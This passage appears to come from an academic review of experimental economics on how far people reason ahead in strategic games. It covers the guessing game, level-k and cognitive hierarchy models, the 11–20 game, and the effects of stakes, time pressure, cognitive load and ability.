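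Errors can reduce earnings by more than the effort of following a rule does. Suppose two grim-trigger players each have a 5 per cent chance per round of wrongly moving to the punishing state. The probability that both are still cooperating after ten rounds is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. With the Heidelberg payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75, such errors reduce each player's average earnings by roughly 5 units per round, more than four times the price of carrying out tit-for-tat. A model that only deducts a fixed amount for each state in a strategy omits this loss, which falls on both the player who makes the mistake and the partner.

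Players seem to take their partners' ability into account. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told people how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less able.

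## Models and experiments on reasoning several steps ahead

A player who distrusts a less able partner has judged how well that partner reasons. In another group of models, deliberation consists entirely of such thoughts about other people. A player works out what the others will do, then what they will do if they have worked that out too, and so on. The number of steps measures how much the player deliberates.

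### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the guessing game, also called the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67. If everyone sees this and stays below 67, the target cannot exceed 44, and if everyone sees that too, it cannot exceed 30. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads everyone to 0, the only equilibrium.

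Real players stop much earlier, and economists developed the level-k model in the 1990s to describe where. A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks any number, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In a large group, where one person's number hardly moves the average, a level-k player chooses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ:

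| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number chosen | 50 on average | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

*On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) reports that choices in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments clustered around the numbers given by one or two steps of reasoning. If the target is half the average, those numbers are 25 and 12.5, and the clusters do move down when experimenters use a smaller fraction.

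A player who works out the equilibrium and chooses 0 usually loses. If two of ten players choose 50, four choose 33, three choose 22 and one chooses 0, the average is 29.8. The target is two-thirds of that, or 19.9, so the players who chose 22 win. A player wins by reasoning one step further than the others. So someone who chooses 33 may be unable to reason further, or may have reasoned further and decided that the others would not.

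In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, rather than all exactly one level below. A level-2 player who thinks that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1 expects an average of 40, and so chooses 26.7 instead of 22.2.

### When another step is worth taking

Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model separately how far a player can reason and how far it makes sense to reason against a given opponent. They illustrate the model with a version of the 11–20 game (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012). Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 tokens and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one token less than the other receives 20 more.

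Someone who ignores the other player does best by asking for 20, so 20 is the natural level-0 choice. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and each further step lowers the number by one. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 84 per cent of people chose a number from 17 to 20, which corresponds to levels 0 to 3. In their game, the best reply to 11 is 20, so the reasoning eventually cycles. Alaoui and Penta removed the cycle by giving both players 10 extra tokens if they choose the same number, which makes 11 the best reply to itself.

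In the model, each step of reasoning has a cost, which depends on the player's ability, and a value, which depends on the payoffs. The player stops before the first step whose cost exceeds its value. When deciding whether to continue, players consider only the next step, because they cannot weigh insights they have not yet had. Bear and Rand's players also deliberate only when it is worth the cost, but they need to deliberate only once to decide what to do.

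In part of their analysis, Alaoui and Penta set the value of a step equal to the most that a player could gain by abandoning the current choice, over everything the opponent might do. Take a player who is currently inclined to ask for 20. The largest possible gain arises if the opponent asks for 19, because asking for 18 then earns 38 instead of 20. The value of the first step is therefore 18. The table applies this formula to bonuses of 20 and 80 tokens, with invented costs for one player:

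| Step | Choice it leads to | Cost of the step | Value if the bonus is 20 | Value if the bonus is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10 | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 | 17 | 25 | 21 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 60 | 22 | 82 |
| 5 | 15 | 90 | 23 | 83 |

This player takes two steps for a bonus of 20 and four for a bonus of 80. The effort need not rise with every step. Someone who notices that the same argument applies at every step may find that the remaining steps take almost no effort and go straight to 11.

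The number of steps a player has taken limits the choice but does not determine it. Players reply to what they expect from the opponent, and they cannot expect the opponent to take a step that they have not thought of themselves. If the opponent knows how able the player is, then

level played = 1 + the smaller of (the player's own steps − 1) and (the steps the player expects of the opponent).

A player who has taken five steps may thus choose different numbers against different people:

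| What the player believes | Choice expected of the opponent | Player's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent can take at least as many steps | 16 | 15 |
| The opponent can take three steps and knows that the player can take more | 17 | 16 |
| The opponent can take three steps but thinks that the player can take only one | 18 | 17 |

Only the choice of 15 shows how far this player can reason. An experimenter who saw the player choose 17 would record three steps of reasoning, two fewer than the player can do.

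### Changing the stakes and the opponent

According to the 2014 version of their paper, Alaoui and Penta tested these predictions on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. They divided half of the students by subject, into sciences and humanities. They gave the other half a test of logical puzzles and told each student whether their score was high or low. Students then played the modified 11–20 game against someone from their own group and against someone from the other group.

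In a further condition, they learned that two members of the other group had played each other, and that they would play against the number one of those two had picked. The opponent in this condition had been thinking about somebody from the weaker or stronger group, not about the student. Everyone also played all three conditions with a bonus of 80 tokens, and nobody saw any results until the end. The average choices were:

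| Group | Bonus | Against own group | Against the other group | Against a member of the other group who was playing within that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences or high score | 20 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Sciences or high score | 80 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score | 20 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score | 80 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus lowered the average number chosen in all six comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. With the smaller bonus, students in the sciences or high-score group chose higher numbers against people they had reason to think less able. The rise from 17.3 to 17.7 was only marginally significant, but the rise to 18.0 was clear. The other group did not adjust, which fits the model if these students were already reasoning as far as they could.

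With the larger bonus, the opponent's group no longer mattered much. Alaoui and Penta infer that the stronger students expected the weaker ones to think nearly as hard as themselves once enough money was at stake. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

Students could have chosen lower numbers when the bonus was larger without reasoning any further ahead. Suppose a player thinks the opponent will choose 20 with a probability of 30 per cent, 19 with 34 per cent, 18 with 20 per cent and 17 with 16 per cent. With a bonus of 20, asking for 19 earns 28.4 on average and asking for 18 earns 26.8. With a bonus of 80, they earn 46.4 and 47.2, so the player switches to 18 without any change in beliefs. The larger bonus makes the higher chance of winning it with 18 matter more than the extra token from asking for 19.

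Haphazard choices could also have lowered the average. Someone who picks at random from 11 to 20 averages 15.5, almost exactly the average in the humanities and low-score group at the higher stakes. The group was not simply guessing, because its most common choices were still 18 and 17, but a minority who scattered their choices would lower the average just as deeper reasoning does. The deeper choices were not profitable either, since the best request given what others did was 17 or 18, and the equilibrium choice of 11 earned the least in nearly every condition.

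Stronger support comes from games in which reasoning further ahead eventually leads back to where it started. In matching pennies, the row player wins by matching the column player's move, and the column player wins by avoiding a match. In experiments by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, a row player normally earned 80 for a match and 40 otherwise. Goeree and Holt then changed the prize for one of the matches to 320 or 44. Equilibrium theory predicted that row players would still choose each move half the time, but 96 per cent chose the move with the changed prize when it was 320, and only 2 per cent when it was 44.

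Alaoui and Penta's formula explains this without assuming that players ignore their opponents. A row player whose reasoning cycles between the two moves stops where the next step has the least value. When the prize is 320, the player can gain at most 40 by switching away from the move with the prize and at most 280 by switching away from the other move, so the player is likely to stop at the move with the prize. When the prize is 44, the player can gain at most 40 by switching away from the move with the prize and at most 4 by switching away from the other, so the player is likely to stop at the other move.

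Alaoui and Penta fitted one number, the share of less able players, to the game with the prize of 320. The model then predicted that nobody would choose the move with the prize of 44, and 2 per cent did. It also predicted that 84 per cent of column players would respond to this correctly, and 80 per cent did. These predictions are impressive for a model with one free number, although it also needs assumptions about which move each player considers first.

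### Time limits and the passage of time

If each step of reasoning takes time, people under time pressure should take fewer steps. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter tested this in 2006 by having people play a guessing game repeatedly under tighter or looser time limits. The limits made little difference to guesses in the first round. In later rounds, people with more time approached the equilibrium faster and earned more, so the extra time seems to have helped them learn from results more than reason at the start.

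Kocher and Sutter also paid some hurried participants more for answering quickly. These people decided much faster, and their decisions were no worse. In a passage that Decision Science News reproduces, Kocher and Sutter suspect that the chance of higher pay made people concentrate harder. That would fit Alaoui and Penta's model, in which larger rewards lead people to reason more. It also means that a deadline and a reward for speed are not interchangeable ways of preventing deliberation.

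Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman recorded how guesses change while a person thinks, first in *The Process of Choice in Guessing Games* (2010) and then in a 2015 article. Participants had 180 seconds and could select a new number at any time. The computer then drew one second at random, and the number selected at that second counted, so participants did best by picking a number at once and changing it whenever they thought of a better one. They won $10 if they came closer to the target than eight students who had played among themselves a few days earlier, so the target did not change while they thought.

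Early guesses averaged about 50, as the level-k model assumes for level 0. Average sophistication rose with time, but only among some participants. The researchers classed 28 of the 60 people as naive because, some time into the game, they still chose numbers too high to be sensible, such as those above 67. These players averaged about 50 throughout, while the other 32 moved towards lower numbers.

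The classification partly produces this contrast, since people who choose very high numbers will have a higher average. Still, the results suggest why a time limit can have little effect on the average guess. If nearly half of a group would not use extra time to reason further, a time limit can only reduce the reasoning of the others. The final guesses also resembled those in ordinary guessing games with limits of 30 and 180 seconds, which suggests that recording people's guesses did not change how they reasoned.

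People can also reason further simply by returning to a problem. Roberto Weber had people play the guessing game ten times without telling them any results, and their average guess fell significantly. Some may have lowered their guesses only because they expected others to do so. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman excluded this possibility by fixing the target in advance.

Time pressure shifted choices in the 11–20 game toward those usually associated with deeper reasoning. Florian Lindner and Matthias Sutter reported in 2013 that hurried players came closer to equilibrium than unhurried ones, though they acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. In Arad and Rubinstein's original game, equilibrium requires players to mix their requests, choosing 20 only 5 per cent of the time and 15 or 16 half of the time. Lindner and Sutter suggested that time pressure makes large requests less attractive.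 A hurried player who picks more haphazardly would also choose low numbers more often, and so would appear closer to equilibrium without reasoning even one step ahead.

Decision times fit the more conventional view that extra steps of reasoning take longer. In Rubinstein's 2007 data, people who guessed 33 or 22 in the guessing game took longer on average than people who made other guesses. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Johannes Buckenmaier also reported in 2021 that people take longer over choices that require more steps. As with cooperation, a slow decision may reflect a difficult choice rather than good reasoning. David Gill and Victoria Prowse found that people who thought for longer than they normally would in a given situation won less often and earned less. Confusion may have slowed them down.

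### Memory load

In *Cognitive Load and Strategic Sophistication* (Allred, Duffy and Smith, 2014), 308 people at Rutgers University played several one-shot games while remembering a binary number. Each person had to remember three digits in some games (a light load) and nine in others (a heavy load). The researchers expected the heavy load to make people less sophisticated in every game.

In a guessing game with numbers from 0 to 10, people who had to remember nine digits chose higher numbers, which the level-k model counts as less sophisticated. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter, Michael Graham and Jesse Wolf, in which people under cognitive load expected others to guess higher and were worse at choosing the best reply to those expectations. But in a version of the 11–20 game with requests from 1 to 10, people remembering nine digits chose lower numbers, which the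 model counts as more sophisticated.

Allred and colleagues explain the difference by two opposing effects of cognitive load. Load makes calculation harder, but it also makes people aware that they are at a disadvantage, so they expect a sharper opponent. Suppose, in Alaoui and Penta's terms, that an unburdened player could take six steps in the simple game but expects the opponent to take only one, and so plays level 2. Under load, the player can take only three steps but expects at least two from the opponent, and so plays level 3. In a harder game, where even an unburdened player can take only two steps, load may reduce this to one and so lower the player's level.

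Random error could explain both results more simply. Players who are not under load tend to choose low numbers in the guessing game and high ones in the request game. Load could make choices more erratic and pull both averages towards the middle, which looks like less sophistication in the guessing game and more in the request game. Recalde and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when mistakes affected contributions to a public good.

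Allred and colleagues also report a finding that error does not explain. When they told 144 participants whether the opponent had a long or a short number to remember, people under heavy load adjusted their choices to this information more than people under light load did. This supports the idea that load makes people think about their relative standing. The published version, *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication* (2016), concludes more cautiously that the effect of load on sophistication does not persist across classes of games. Load also affected people's choices and their stated beliefs about the opponent differently, whereas in a level-k model choices follow directly from beliefs.

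### Ability

Experiments on ability fit the model better than those on load. Gill and Prowse reported in 2016 that people with higher scores on a reasoning test chose numbers closer to equilibrium in a repeated guessing game and earned more. They also estimated each person's level and found that more able players reasoned further against more able opponents, while less able players did not adjust. The Barcelona students had shown a similar pattern, which makes sense if only people who can reason further than they need to can choose how many steps to use. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) extends the study of levels, beliefs and cognitive ability to repeated games.

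Both teams compared people who differ in ability, but these people may also differ in other ways, such as patience or familiarity with number puzzles. Cognitive load experiments avoid this problem because the same person plays with and without the load, but the load may also change what that person expects of others. Neither method isolates how many steps ahead a person can reason.

### Whether level-0 play is intuition

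A person's level describes their choice and not how they arrived at it, so level 0 does not always correspond to intuition, and higher levels do not always correspond to deliberation. Evans and Stanovich's definition partly supports linking higher levels to deliberation, because a level-1 player has to suppose that others will choose in a certain way and work out a reply, which is hypothetical thinking. But someone who has met the guessing game before may choose 22 immediately from memory, and someone else may think for a minute, become confused and choose 50.

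Level 0 also represents different things in different games. In the 11–20 game it is an attractive option, the largest sure payment. In the guessing game it is a spread of numbers averaging 50, and players need not feel drawn to any of them. Alaoui and Penta call the starting point an anchor and do not explain where it comes from. Bear and Rand's model does offer an explanation, but the habits it describes come from dealing with other people, whereas a level-0 player ignores other people.

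A model can combine the two approaches by using a social habit as the anchor. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who starts from a habit of cooperating defects after one step of reasoning and at every later step. In the stag hunt, a player who starts by expecting both to hunt stag never has a reason to switch. If the player instead starts by expecting the other to choose at random, hare is the best reply with the payoffs used earlier, and it remains so at every later step.

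In the hawk-dove game, each further step of reasoning reverses the choice. A player who expects a hawk chooses dove, and a player who reasons one step further expects a dove and chooses hawk. Taking more steps therefore has no general tendency to make people more or less cooperative. In the experiment by Bilancini and colleagues, people who had to wait chose dove more often, which would fit one step of reasoning from the expectation of a hawk. But Alaoui and Penta assume that players always calculate best replies correctly and are limited only in how many they work through. That assumption fails for most people in the experiment, who did not reply well even to their own stated beliefs.
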